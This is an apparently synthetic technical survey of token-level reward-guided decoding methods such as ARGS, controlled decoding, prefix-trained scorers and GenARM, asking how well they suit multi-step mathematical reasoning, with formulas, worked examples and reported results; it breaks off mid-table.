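# Token-level reward-guided decoding applied to multi-step reasoning

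## How a reward model steers text one token at a time

Token-level reward-guided decoding changes what a language model writes without retraining it. As the language model produces an answer, a second model, called the reward model, scores the text so far, and the score raises or lowers the odds of each possible next token. Researchers proposed several versions in 2023 and 2024, chiefly as a cheaper substitute for the reinforcement learning that developers use to make chatbots helpful and harmless. They tested these versions on dialogue, summarization, and controlling sentiment and toxic language.

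In multi-step reasoning, the lines written so far often do not show whether a proof will reach the theorem or a dead end, whereas half of a courteous reply is normally courteous already. There is little direct evidence on how token-level guidance performs on proofs and derivations, and those who expect trouble disagree about its cause. Some blame the reward model, because it learned from finished answers. Others argue that an unfinished derivation can be scored by its chance of ending correctly, and would train a model to predict that chance. Still others would score only complete steps, or only complete solutions.

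### Decoding, rewards and search

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Its input at each step is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the answer so far. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one and adds it to the prefix. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the k most likely. Neither rule changes earlier tokens, so a mistaken token stays in the prefix and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

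The base model here is the frozen language model whose probabilities a method adjusts, and it may already have been fine-tuned. The adjustment comes from a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual reward model as a transformer, like the language model, with an output layer that produces this number.

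The training data are pairs. Human raters see two finished answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the scores of the two answers into a probability of preference. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it in this form, with x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one:

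P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))]

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' preferences as probable as possible. The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 in the preferred answer's favor gives about 0.88. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a reward of 2.2 is meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

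Training also compares answers using only the reward model's score at the last token. The network reads an answer from left to right and could return a score at every token, but ordinary training discards the earlier scores, as Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*.

In mathematics and programming, a mechanical check can sometimes replace the learned reward model. This verifiable reward is 1 if the finished work passes a test and 0 otherwise. The test may be whether the final answer equals the known answer, or whether a proof assistant (software that checks each inference of a formal proof) accepts the proof. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) includes a reward of this type for a task with one optimal sequence of activities. A program extracts the proposed sequence from a marked field in the output, and the reward is 1 if it matches the optimal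 sequence and 0 otherwise. Such a reward ignores tone and fluency, which partly determine human preferences, and it cannot be computed until the answer is complete.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use either kind of reward while keeping the base model frozen. The base model generates N complete answers, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model scores only finished texts, the kind of input it was trained on. However, generating N answers takes more compute than generating one, and the user sees no output until all N are finished.

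Beam search, by contrast, works on unfinished text. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, say four, extends each in several ways, scores all the extensions and keeps the best four. In the classical version, the score is the probability that the language model assigns to the text. In reward-guided versions, a second model supplies all or part of the score. Any model in that role is a prefix scorer, whatever it was trained to predict. In token-level guidance, a prefix scorer influences the choice of every token.

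### ARGS

*ARGS*, short for "Alignment as Reward-Guided Search" (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), introduced what is probably the simplest version of the idea. The method needs a base model, an ordinary reward model trained on pairs of finished answers, and two settings: a number of candidates k and a weight w. One round goes as follows.

1. The base model computes its scores for the next token, and the method keeps the k likeliest tokens.
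2. For each candidate token v, the reward model scores the prefix with v appended to it.
3. Each candidate receives the total LM(v | prefix) + w · r(prefix, v), where LM(v | prefix) is the base model's own score for v.
4. The candidate with the highest total joins the prefix, and the next round begins.

The procedure stops when the answer reaches the desired length. With w = 0, it is plain greedy decoding. A stochastic variant samples one of the k candidates with probability proportional to exp(total / temperature), so lower temperatures make the candidate with the highest total more likely to be chosen.

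If LM(v | prefix) is a log-probability, exponentiating the total gives the base probability multiplied by exp(w · r). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents token-level guidance in general in this form. At a weight of w = 1.5, each extra unit of reward multiplies a token's odds by about 4.5, so two extra units multiply them by about 20.

An invented example shows how this can affect a line of algebra. The prefix is "3x + 5 = 20, so 3x =", and the two most likely next tokens are "15", which is correct, and "25", which comes from adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. The base model gives them log-probabilities of -0.1 and -2.8, or roughly 90 and 6 per cent, and the reward model gives the two extended prefixes scores of 0.2 and 2.2.

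| Next token | Log-probability | Reward | 1.5 × reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | -0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 25 | -2.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

ARGS selects "25", although the base model alone was about fifteen times as likely to write "15" as "25". The log-probability gap of 2.7 favours "15" and the reward gap of 2.0 favours "25", so ARGS selects the wrong token whenever the weight w is above 1.35. At w = 1 it would have selected the right one. The stochastic variant helps only partly, because at a temperature of 1, a draw between these two tokens would still produce "25" about 57 per cent of the time.

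The numbers in this example are invented, so they do not show how often real reward models make such errors. The decoding rule has no separate protection for correctness, so a large enough error in the reward score overrides a base model that is both right and confident. Bradley-Terry training on finished answers does not directly constrain the scores of half-written lines. Once "25" is in the prefix, the natural next line divides 25 by 3.

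Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the preferred replies. They then trained the reward model from this fine-tuned model, and it scored the preferred reply higher in 74.58 per cent of the validation pairs. With ten candidates, a weight of 1.5 and continuations of at most 128 tokens, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over greedy decoding. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 300 prompts, ARGS won or tied in 64.33 per cent of cases.

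The gain in reward is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same reward model steered and graded the text. The GPT-4 comparison avoids this problem, but greedy decoding is easy to beat because it tends to repeat itself. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the question of how many strings of Christmas lights the user wants to connect appears three times in the greedy reply. Against top-k sampling, the share of wins and ties for ARGS fell to 54.33 per cent, so GPT-4 preferred the unguided reply almost 46 per cent of the time.

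As the weight w grew, the average reward climbed to a peak and then fell, and at large weights the replies also drifted away from the content of their prompts. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards over the coherence of the whole reply. The drop in reward is more telling because the same reward model scored both the prefixes and the finished answers. Even in dialogue, then, a prefix with a high score may not lead to an answer with a high score.

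The method evaluates the reward model k times for each token, though the reward model can be smaller than the base model. Using ten candidates and OPT-2.7b, an open model from 2022, Khanov and colleagues found that generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

### Controlled decoding

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) first defines what the score of an unfinished answer should be. The reward is zero at every token except the end-of-answer token, where it equals the reward of the whole answer. The score, or value, of a prefix is the expected final reward if the base model continues from there by itself. With a verifiable reward, this is the probability that the base model finishes correctly.

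The decoding rule follows from an explicit trade-off. Steering should raise the value, but it should also keep the next-token probabilities close to those of the base model, since a model that drifts far from its original distribution tends to get worse at everything else. Mudgal and colleagues measure the drift by the KL divergence, a standard quantity that is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as they part. Let p(z) be the base model's probability for the token z after the current prefix, π(z) the probability after steering, and V(prefix, z) the value once z has joined the prefix. The objective to maximise is the expected gain in value, times a weight λ, minus the divergence:

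Σ π(z) · { λ · [V(prefix, z) − V(prefix)] − log[π(z) / p(z)] }

The sum runs over all tokens. V(prefix) is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the choice, and the remaining terms fit under one logarithm:

Σ π(z) · log[ p(z) · exp(λ · V(prefix, z)) / π(z) ]

Apart from a constant, this is the negative of the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to p(z) · exp(λ · V(prefix, z)). A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best choice is therefore unique:

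π(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(λ · V(prefix, z))

The proof holds for the true value, which nobody can compute because it averages over every possible continuation. A trained prefix scorer has to approximate it, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the scorer is. The definition also assumes that the unsteered base model writes the rest of the answer, but in practice the steering continues. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level objective used in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

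Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, uses an earlier method by Yang and Klein. The base model writes a complete answer to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix of the answer. This target is crude, because a good opening followed by a bad ending gets the reward of the bad ending. But training on squared errors pulls each prediction towards the average of its targets, and the average reward over many rollouts (completions sampled from a prefix to the end) is by definition that prefix's value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the method moves the scorer in the right direction on average, provided that the base model wrote the training answers.

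CD-Q trains the scorer so that the value of a prefix equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens, and the value at the end of the answer equals the reward. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.7 to a token after which the scorer returns 0.8, and 0.3 to a token after which it returns 0.2. The training target for the current prefix is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The final reward first affects the value at the last token, then the values at earlier tokens as training proceeds. CD-Q can learn from answers that another model wrote, which CD-FUDGE, strictly speaking, cannot. But it needs the base model's probabilities during training, and its targets depend on estimates that start out as guesses.

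A trained scorer can be used in two ways. Tokenwise control applies the formula above to every token. In blockwise guidance, the base model generates K continuations of M tokens each, with its probabilities unchanged. The scorer rates each continuation once, at its end, and the best one is added to the prefix. This repeats until the answer ends. If a block is long enough to hold a whole answer, blockwise guidance becomes best-of-N, with the scorer used to select the answer.

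Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorers. Their first reward was the length of a reply, because length can be measured without noise and success is unambiguous. Tokenwise control achieved a better trade-off between length and drift than DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the model on preferences. Blockwise guidance with CD-Q, choosing among 6 continuations at a time, reached about the same length and drift as best-of-N with 50 complete replies.

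Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. The reward now came from a model trained on Anthropic's preference pairs, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the replies against those of the unguided base model. Tokenwise guidance improved little on the baselines. Blockwise guidance helped substantially with either scorer, and longer blocks generally worked better, but neither scorer matched best-of-N. On summaries of Reddit posts, the comparison included only the blockwise version of CD-Q, which beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-N.

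The scorers may be part of the reason. Mudgal and colleagues gave each model pairs of complete replies and counted how often the reply people preferred got the higher score. The reward model was right on 70.9% of the test pairs, CD-FUDGE on 62.9% and CD-Q on 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Complete replies are the easiest case because there is no future left to predict. Value and reward coincide, so a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model it learned from, but both scorers fell about eight percentage points short. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this gap to noise in the training data. They consider the test necessary but not sufficient, and they report no such accuracy for half-written replies.

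The gap also makes it harder to explain why best-of-N won. Best-of-N scored finished replies, and it used the reward model, which was more accurate than the learned scorer. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages. However, blockwise CD-Q matched best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness when the researchers switched the base model to PaLM 2-XS and kept the old scorer without retraining it. This is a little surprising, because a value is defined relative to the model that continues the text, and the scorer had learned values for a different model. The mismatch evidently mattered little for these conversational qualities.

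### A reward out of place, and a value

ARGS and controlled decoding use almost the same rule. Both multiply the base model's probability by the exponential of a weighted score, and literature reviews tend to group them together. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes both as methods in which a reward model or value function evaluates the expected reward of each candidate token. This accurately describes the aim of controlled decoding but overstates what ARGS does. ARGS uses a reward model for finished answers to score partial ones. Those scores may track the expected final reward, but nothing in the training ensures that they do.

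Nikulkov tested how well ordinary reward models judge incomplete answers. He trained Bradley-Terry reward models from seven starting models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and had them pick the better of two answers. Their choices matched the preference labels in 83.9 to 93.5 per cent of cases when they were given the complete texts, but in only 48.0 to 60.1 per cent when they were given the first half of each answer, which is close to chance for most of the models. Some of this drop is unavoidable because an answer can go wrong in its second half, but most of it was avoidable for the larger models. When Nikulkov added training terms that tie each intermediate output to the final one, so that it approximates a value, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on first halves rose from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, and it kept its accuracy on complete answers.

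Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, again on conversational tasks. They steered small models at every token and graded the replies with a reward model not used for steering. On Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS raised the average grade on a set of harmful requests from -6.47 to -3.51 but lowered it on ordinary instructions from 1.81 to -9.57. A scorer trained to predict the final reward from every prefix, much as in CD-FUDGE, reached 12.99 on the harmful requests and 3.13 on the ordinary instructions. A variant that ties only the average of the prefix scores to the final reward reached 16.25 and 5.53. On Llama-3.2-1B, the trained scorers again did best on both tests, while ARGS raised the grade on harmful requests and barely changed it on ordinary instructions.

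The comparison has weaknesses. Each test had only 100 prompts. The value models learned from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while ARGS on Qwen3-1.7B used one with 1.7 billion, so the two designs did not start from equal information. The grader is a different model from the reward models behind both methods, but it belongs to the same family. Still, ARGS fell eleven points below unguided decoding, which is more than one would expect from a smaller reward model alone and is consistent with what Nikulkov found in the middle of answers.

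None of this evidence concerns guided derivations. Neither Khanov and colleagues nor Mudgal and colleagues tested mathematics. Khanov and colleagues leave multi-step reasoning to later work, and Mudgal and colleagues' experiments cover length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries. The token-level methods in Wu's survey control toxicity, sentiment and human preferences, except for one that generates program code and uses the pass rate on test cases as its reward. The survey lists almost all methods for mathematical reasoning separately, under guidance by whole steps. This division reflects what researchers chose to build, and neither of the two original papers reports a failed attempt at mathematics that would explain it.

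## The view that the reward model is at fault

On this view, the decoding rule is sound but the scores it uses are wrong, because ARGS scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on finished ones. This mismatch should hurt derivations more than conversation, because an unfinished conversational reply looks much like a short reply of the same quality. Researchers can test this view by replacing the reward model with a better scorer of unfinished answers and changing nothing else. If the view is right, the same decoding rule should then work.

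### What training on finished answers leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that ordinary reward training puts no constraint on the scores of prefixes. Let c_j be the change in score when the j-th token joins the text. The score of the first i tokens is then the sum of the changes so far:

r(first i tokens) = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_i

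The score of a complete answer is the sum of the changes in score at each token. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the scores of complete answers, so it depends on this sum but not on how the sum is divided among the tokens. The scores of partial answers can therefore take any values without affecting the loss.

The lines of a correct four-line solution with a final score of 4 might contribute 1, 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0, 0 and 4, or -5, 3, 3 and 3, and the loss would be the same. In the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every prefix scores 0 until the end, so all candidate tokens get the same bonus and guided decoding behaves like the base model until the last token. The third division is worse because the opening of a correct solution scores -5, and ARGS would steer towards almost any other opening.

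The theorem is about the loss, however, and a real network is more constrained than the proof assumes. It uses the same weights for prefixes and complete answers, so an answer that lacks only its last word will probably score much like the whole. How much this helps has to be measured. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, cut a quarter of them at 25 per cent of their length, a quarter at 50 and a quarter at 75, and left the rest whole. Two people picked the more promising text in each pair. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50, 43 and 50 per cent of the pairs cut at those three lengths, and on 80 per cent of the complete pairs. With at most ten pairs at each length this is very weak evidence, but the result is in the same direction as that of Nikulkov's much larger test on the first halves of answers.

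### Training on prefixes

The obvious remedy is to train on what the decoder will see. Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss and apply it at every length i, with y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one, and σ for the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability:

loss_i = -log σ( r(first i tokens of y_w) - r(first i tokens of y_l) )

No human has compared the prefixes, so each one inherits the label of the answer it came from. Prefixes of randomly sampled lengths are enough. On summaries, the benefit levelled off once there were about one and a half times as many prefixes as original answers.

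With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a training answer beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. The score therefore forecasts the endings in the training answers, but the base model may write different ones.

Rashid and colleagues also work out what the steered model samples from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its standard form, aims at a policy (a probability distribution over texts) proportional to the base model's probability times exp(β · r), where β sets the strength of the reward. Token-level guidance gives the candidate z a weight of p(z) · exp(β · r(prefix, z)). Dividing every weight by exp(β · r(prefix)) changes nothing, since that factor is the same for all candidates. The base probability p(z) is itself a ratio, the probability of the longer text over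 that of the shorter one. Together these steps give

π(z) ∝ [ p(prefix, z) · exp(β · r(prefix, z)) ] / [ p(prefix) · exp(β · r(prefix)) ]

The numerator is the ideal policy for texts of length i, and the denominator is the ideal policy for texts of length i - 1. A single language model's next-token probability is also such a ratio, but with the same policy in both places. Because the two policies differ here, the steered model does not match any one model that reinforcement learning would produce. An exact match would require a sum over all possible completions, whose number grows exponentially with length, so Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep decoding fast. The mismatch is small when scores change slowly from token to token, but in a derivation a single sign can abruptly change the chance of reaching a correct answer, and there the two policies can differ considerably.

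The experiments moderately support the remedy. GPT2-large, a small model from 2019, summarized Reddit posts, and a separate reward model for finished answers scored 100 summaries per method. ARGS averaged 1.57. The prefix-trained scorer averaged 2.06 under the same greedy rule, and this is the figure to compare with ARGS because only the scorer's training differs. When the method sampled its tokens instead, it averaged 2.36, slightly above best-of-10 at 2.20.

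Prefix training's advantage over ARGS nearly disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, with Llama-2-7b as the base model. ARGS and the greedy prefix-trained version both averaged -0.97. The sampling version averaged -0.88, but its difference from ARGS was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Best-of-10 scored 0.17. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, the prefix-trained scorer reached 0.21, compared with 0.01 for ARGS and 1.15 for best-of-10. Rashid and colleagues also tested English-to-German translation, which is closer than conversation to a task with right answers. ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, while the prefix-trained scorer raised it to 33.2. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.5, however, so the order could be due to chance.

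### Labels that a prefix inherits

Four of the five researchers who proposed this remedy later criticized it in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They object to the assumption that every prefix of the preferred answer is better than the rejected answer's prefix of the same length. Whether this matters for a derivation depends on where the two answers diverge.

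Suppose two students solve 2(3x - 1) = 4x + 10 and write the same three correct lines:

1. 6x - 2 = 4x + 10
2. 6x - 4x - 2 = 10
3. 2x - 2 = 10

One solution continues with 2x = 10 + 2 and finds x = 6, while the other writes 2x = 10 - 2 and finds x = 4. The prefixes are identical until the sign in line 4, so they get equal scores and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The first prefixes to differ end in "10 +" and "10 -", and the inherited label is right at exactly the token where the error occurs. It is also right for all the longer prefixes. For this pair, prefix training does better than ordinary training, which compares only the finished texts and so can't locate the error in the sign rather than the last line.

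The second pair concerns the sum of the squares of the roots of x² - 5x + 3 = 0. The rejected derivation starts with the short method, using the fact that the roots add up to 5 and multiply to 3 to get 5² - 2 · 3, but then miscalculates 25 - 6 as 21. The preferred derivation fails twice to factor the polynomial over the integers, then uses the quadratic formula and gets the correct answer, 19. At twenty tokens, prefix training raises the score of the preferred derivation, which so far contains a failed attempt at factoring, and lowers the score of the rejected one, which already contains the right method.

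One such pair is only noise, but the errors average out over a large dataset only if good openings usually led to good endings in the data. The proof in the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues uses three comparisons in which they did not, and the same arithmetic applies to the roots problem. Suppose the data contain three pairs, each with one solution that opens with the sum and product of the roots and one that opens with the quadratic formula. The first kind wins once and loses twice because its writers tended to make mistakes in the final subtraction. A perfectly trained scorer then gives the sum-and-product opening a one-in-three chance of winning, a score gap of log(1/2), or about -0.69. At a weight of 1.5, guidance cuts the odds of that opening to about 35 per cent of their value under the base model, even if the base model never makes mistakes in subtraction.

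The same paper makes a similar criticism of controlled decoding. Suppose one prefix is equally likely to lead to the best answer, worth 6, or a terrible one, worth -6, while another always leads to an answer worth 4. The first prefix has a value of 0 and the second a value of 4, so the decoder rejects the prefix that could lead to the best answer. Rashid and colleagues consider it a mistake to improve a base model with scores that depend on that base model. They would score each prefix by its best possible completion, and train the scorer so that a prefix's score equals the highest score one token later. Their network returns the scores of all possible next tokens at once, so finding the maximum takes little compute and decoding is fast.

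With Llama-3.2-1B on Reddit summaries, this scorer averaged 2.05 and took 5 minutes for 100 summaries. ARGS averaged 1.46 and took 32 minutes, while the earlier prefix-trained method averaged 1.56 and took 31 minutes. The 0.10 gap between these two is smaller than the standard error of either, so the clear gain from prefix training with GPT2-large did not reappear with this newer model.

The best possible completion is a doubtful standard for scoring partial derivations. With a verifiable reward, every prefix that can still lead to a correct ending scores 1, including the one with 2x = 10 - 2, because a later line could correct the mistake. A sound line 4 and a faulty one would therefore get the same score. Averaging the reward over the base model's own continuations would separate them whenever the base model often fails to correct the mistake.

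### How far prefixes and whole answers should agree

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the assumption behind prefix training an explicit requirement and measure its downside. They call a reward model score-consistent if, whenever one complete answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that, under this condition, always choosing the highest-scoring continuation leads to the highest-scoring answer, whether the search proceeds by tokens, blocks or sentences.

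The requirement is strict enough to force ties between different openings. Suppose three solutions to the roots problem are ranked from best to worst: a correct one by sum and product, a longer correct one by the formula, and one by sum and product with the slip at the end. Because the first beats the second, the sum-and-product opening must score at least as high as the formula opening. Because the second beats the third, the sum-and-product opening must also score no higher. The two openings therefore tie, and a search cannot use the score to choose between them. Such ties occur in any task where one opening can end both better and worse than another, and a search that breaks them at random can miss the best answer despite the theorem.

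Ordinary reward models are far from consistent in this sense. On Anthropic's conversations, Xie and colleagues found that reward models preferred the opening of the better answer in 57 per cent of pairs after 5 tokens and 60 per cent after 50. The researchers then used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare the openings on their own. These judges preferred the opening of the better answer in fewer than 45 per cent of cases after 5 tokens and fewer than 65 per cent after 50. The reward models agreed with the judges in more than 65 per cent of cases at every length.

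These figures qualify the theorem about arbitrary scores. In practice, a reward model's prefix scores do carry information, but mostly about how good the prefix looks by itself and much less about how the answer will end. In conversation, a prefix that looks good often leads to a good answer, but a derivation can look tidy for ten lines and already contain an error that makes the final answer wrong.

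Xie and colleagues conclude that training for consistency alone may damage a reward model's semantic understanding, because so many inherited labels contradict a sensible reading of the text. Their method trains on prefixes but filters them with a second, larger reward model. It keeps a prefix pair only if this reference model also scores the winning answer's prefix higher. The pair's weight grows with the score gap and, by their formula, is about 1.4 for a near tie and about 5.2 for a gap of 3. The filter would probably discard the pair in which a failed factorization is labeled better than the key to the problem. However, the approach is somewhat circular, because the reference model was itself trained on complete answers but is used to score prefixes.

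Removing the filter had a large effect under ARGS. GPT-4 compared the guided replies with the unguided base model's, so 50 per cent means no difference.

| Prefix scorer used with ARGS | Llama-3.2-3B: wins and ties | Llama-3-8B: wins and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.33% | 52.67% |
| Trained on all sampled prefixes | 46.00% | 47.67% |
| Trained on filtered, weighted prefixes | 57.00% | 55.33% |

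Unfiltered prefix training made guidance worse than no guidance. A sample recipe from that version ends in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." The loss is essentially the one Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2024, but they found it equal to or better than ordinary training. The two groups used different reward models, base models and samples of the data, and neither set of experiments explains the disagreement. The filtered version beats the ordinary reward model by less than three points in both columns.

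### A reward written as a sum over tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, do without labels for prefixes. Their reward model has the form of a language model. It gives every possible next token a probability π_r, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

r(answer) = log π_r(y_1) + log π_r(y_2 | y_1) + … + log π_r(y_n | y_1 … y_(n-1))

Training uses the usual pairs of complete answers and the usual loss. During decoding, each term serves directly as the reward for its token:

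π(z) ∝ p(z) · π_r(z | prefix)^(1/β)

In this formula, a smaller β means stronger guidance. One pass through the reward model scores every token in the vocabulary, whereas ARGS evaluates each candidate separately.

The loss again contains only totals, but unlike the earlier prefix scores, the token scores here are not arbitrary, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. Xu and colleagues start from the fact that subtracting a constant from all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. If the constant is the logarithm of Σ exp(r) over all possible answers, the exponentials of the new scores add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. Any distribution over texts splits into next-token probabilities in exactly one way. So every ordinary reward has an equivalent in this form, and the rewards of all complete answers determine the share of each token.

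No dataset contains all complete answers, and this weakens the result for derivations. In the pair that splits at a sign, the terms for the three shared lines cancel, so the loss depends only on how much the sum of the remaining terms in the correct derivation exceeds the sum in the faulty one. A gap of 2 could come entirely from the sign, where it would help the decoder, or from "x = 4" at the end, where it would be too late. Only regularities across many pairs can shift the gap to the sign. In the roots problem, however, GenARM avoids the inherited label. The sum-and-product opening can keep a high reward as long as the tokens of the slip have rewards low enough to bring the derivation's total below that of the preferred answer.

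The proof also does not exactly match the decoding rule, because it concerns distributions over complete answers, while the rule renormalizes after every token. The resulting distributions generally differ, since the rule does not account for whether the base model will be able to complete the answer after a token that π_r favours.

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM in conversation, using the base model and the reward model of the original ARGS experiments, and had GPT-4 compare replies to 300 prompts. GenARM won 65 per cent of its comparisons with ARGS and lost 26 per cent. Against a base model retrained with DPO, GenARM won 48 per cent and lost 45 per cent, while ARGS won 24 per cent and lost 71 per cent. A reply of 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM and 7.7 seconds with ARGS. Because both methods steer at every token, the comparison is good evidence that the scorer makes a large difference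 in this setting.

In a second experiment, which bears on longer texts, a scorer with 7 billion parameters guided Tulu2 models of up to 70 billion on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions. At the largest size, GenARM closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the base model and its DPO-trained version. ARGS produced gibberish with a reward weight of 1.5. Xu and colleagues had to lower the weight to 0.4, and even then ARGS's replies often became incoherent as they grew longer. Many derivations are longer than the 128 tokens on which Khanov and colleagues had tested ARGS.

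### A direct test on school mathematics

Poor transfer to reasoning is mostly inferred from experiments on conversations and summaries. Neither paper by Rashid and his colleagues includes mathematics, and Xu and colleagues leave mathematics and programming to future work. Xie and colleagues, however, ran ARGS on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with step-by-step solutions, using Llama-3.2 base models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They tested an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model and a version of it retrained with the filtered prefix method on pairs of mathematical solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions. The models are small, and only the differences within the table are of interest.

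| Method | 1B, existing scorer | 1B, retrained scorer | 3B, existing scorer | 3B, retrained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0 | – | 61.5 | – |
| ARGS | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Beam search by single tokens | 54.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Beam search by blocks of 30 tokens | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

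ARGS with the existing reward model lowered the smaller base model's score by 8.5 points and the larger one's by 6.5. Xie and colleagues graded the finished solutions with the same reward model that had guided the decoding. The average reward was lower with ARGS than without guidance, falling from -2.45 to -3.82 on the smaller model and from -0.85 to -1.34 on the larger. One would expect this if the reward model's scores for unfinished solutions are unreliable, whatever its mathematical ability. The result therefore suggests that a lack of mathematical ability in the reward model does not explain the lower scores.

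The retrained scorer recovered most of the loss, which also fits this view, but ARGS still ended slightly below the unguided model in both cases. It is also unclear whether training on prefixes caused the improvement, because the retraining added more than 200,000 mathematical examples. Best-of-8, which scores only finished solutions, gained 10.5 points on the smaller model from the same retraining, so much of the improvement may come from learning mathematics. An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs without the prefixes would separate the two effects, but the GSM8K comparison does not include one.

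The numbers are also rough. GPT-4 judged which solutions were correct and was told to fail any that contained a faulty step, which is less objective than checking the final answer. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points on each figure. With the existing scorer and the smaller model, accuracy rises by 13 points from best-of-8 to best-of-16, and best-of-8 is less accurate than no guidance. Xie and colleagues also give the last figure in the table as 69.5 in their text.

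The beam-search results are harder to reconcile with the view that the reward model is at fault. Token-level beam search applied the existing reward model at every token, as ARGS did, but scored slightly above the unguided model at both sizes. It sampled candidates from the base model and kept eight partial solutions, whereas ARGS chose among the 30 most likely tokens and kept one solution. A flawed score can do more harm in ARGS because it can promote a token that the base model would almost never generate, and there is no second solution to fall back on. The reward weight may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues set it to 1.5, the value at which Xu and colleagues had seen ARGS produce gibberish, although weights are not strictly comparable between reward models with different scales. Running ARGS on GSM8K at several smaller weights would show how much of the loss comes from the scores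 and how much from the weight.

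## The view that an unfinished derivation does have a score

An unfinished derivation has an exact score once we specify the model that will finish it. The score is the value from controlled decoding, which under a verifiable reward is the probability that this model reaches the right answer. This probability is defined even when no mathematician could tell from the steps so far whether the approach will work. Researchers who start from this definition agree that ARGS scores prefixes with the wrong quantity, but they see no reason to give up token-level guidance. A scorer can learn the value from final answers, and a short calculation gives the rule for using it to guide decoding.

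### Sampling only the correct solutions

As before, p(z) is the base model's probability for the next token z, and V is the value. The chance that the base model writes z and then finishes correctly is p(z) · V(prefix, z). The chance that it finishes correctly by any route is V(prefix). Dividing one by the other gives the probability of z among the continuations that end correctly:

π(z) = p(z) · V(prefix, z) / V(prefix)

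This is Bayes' rule, and *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) applied it to any property that a finished text either has or lacks. In the test closest to having a verifiable reward, a language model wrote the second line of a couplet, and a program checked whether the line scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. On 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, the unguided GPT2-Medium never met all three conditions. With guidance it met them 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a version fine-tuned for the task. The other tests concerned topic and formality, and none involved mathematics.

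Suppose the base model has three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values after those tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The value before the token is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. The last column shows controlled decoding, which multiplies each token's probability p(z) by exp(λ · V(prefix, z)), with λ = 2.

| Token | Base probability | Value after it | Conditioning rule | Exponential rule, λ = 2 |
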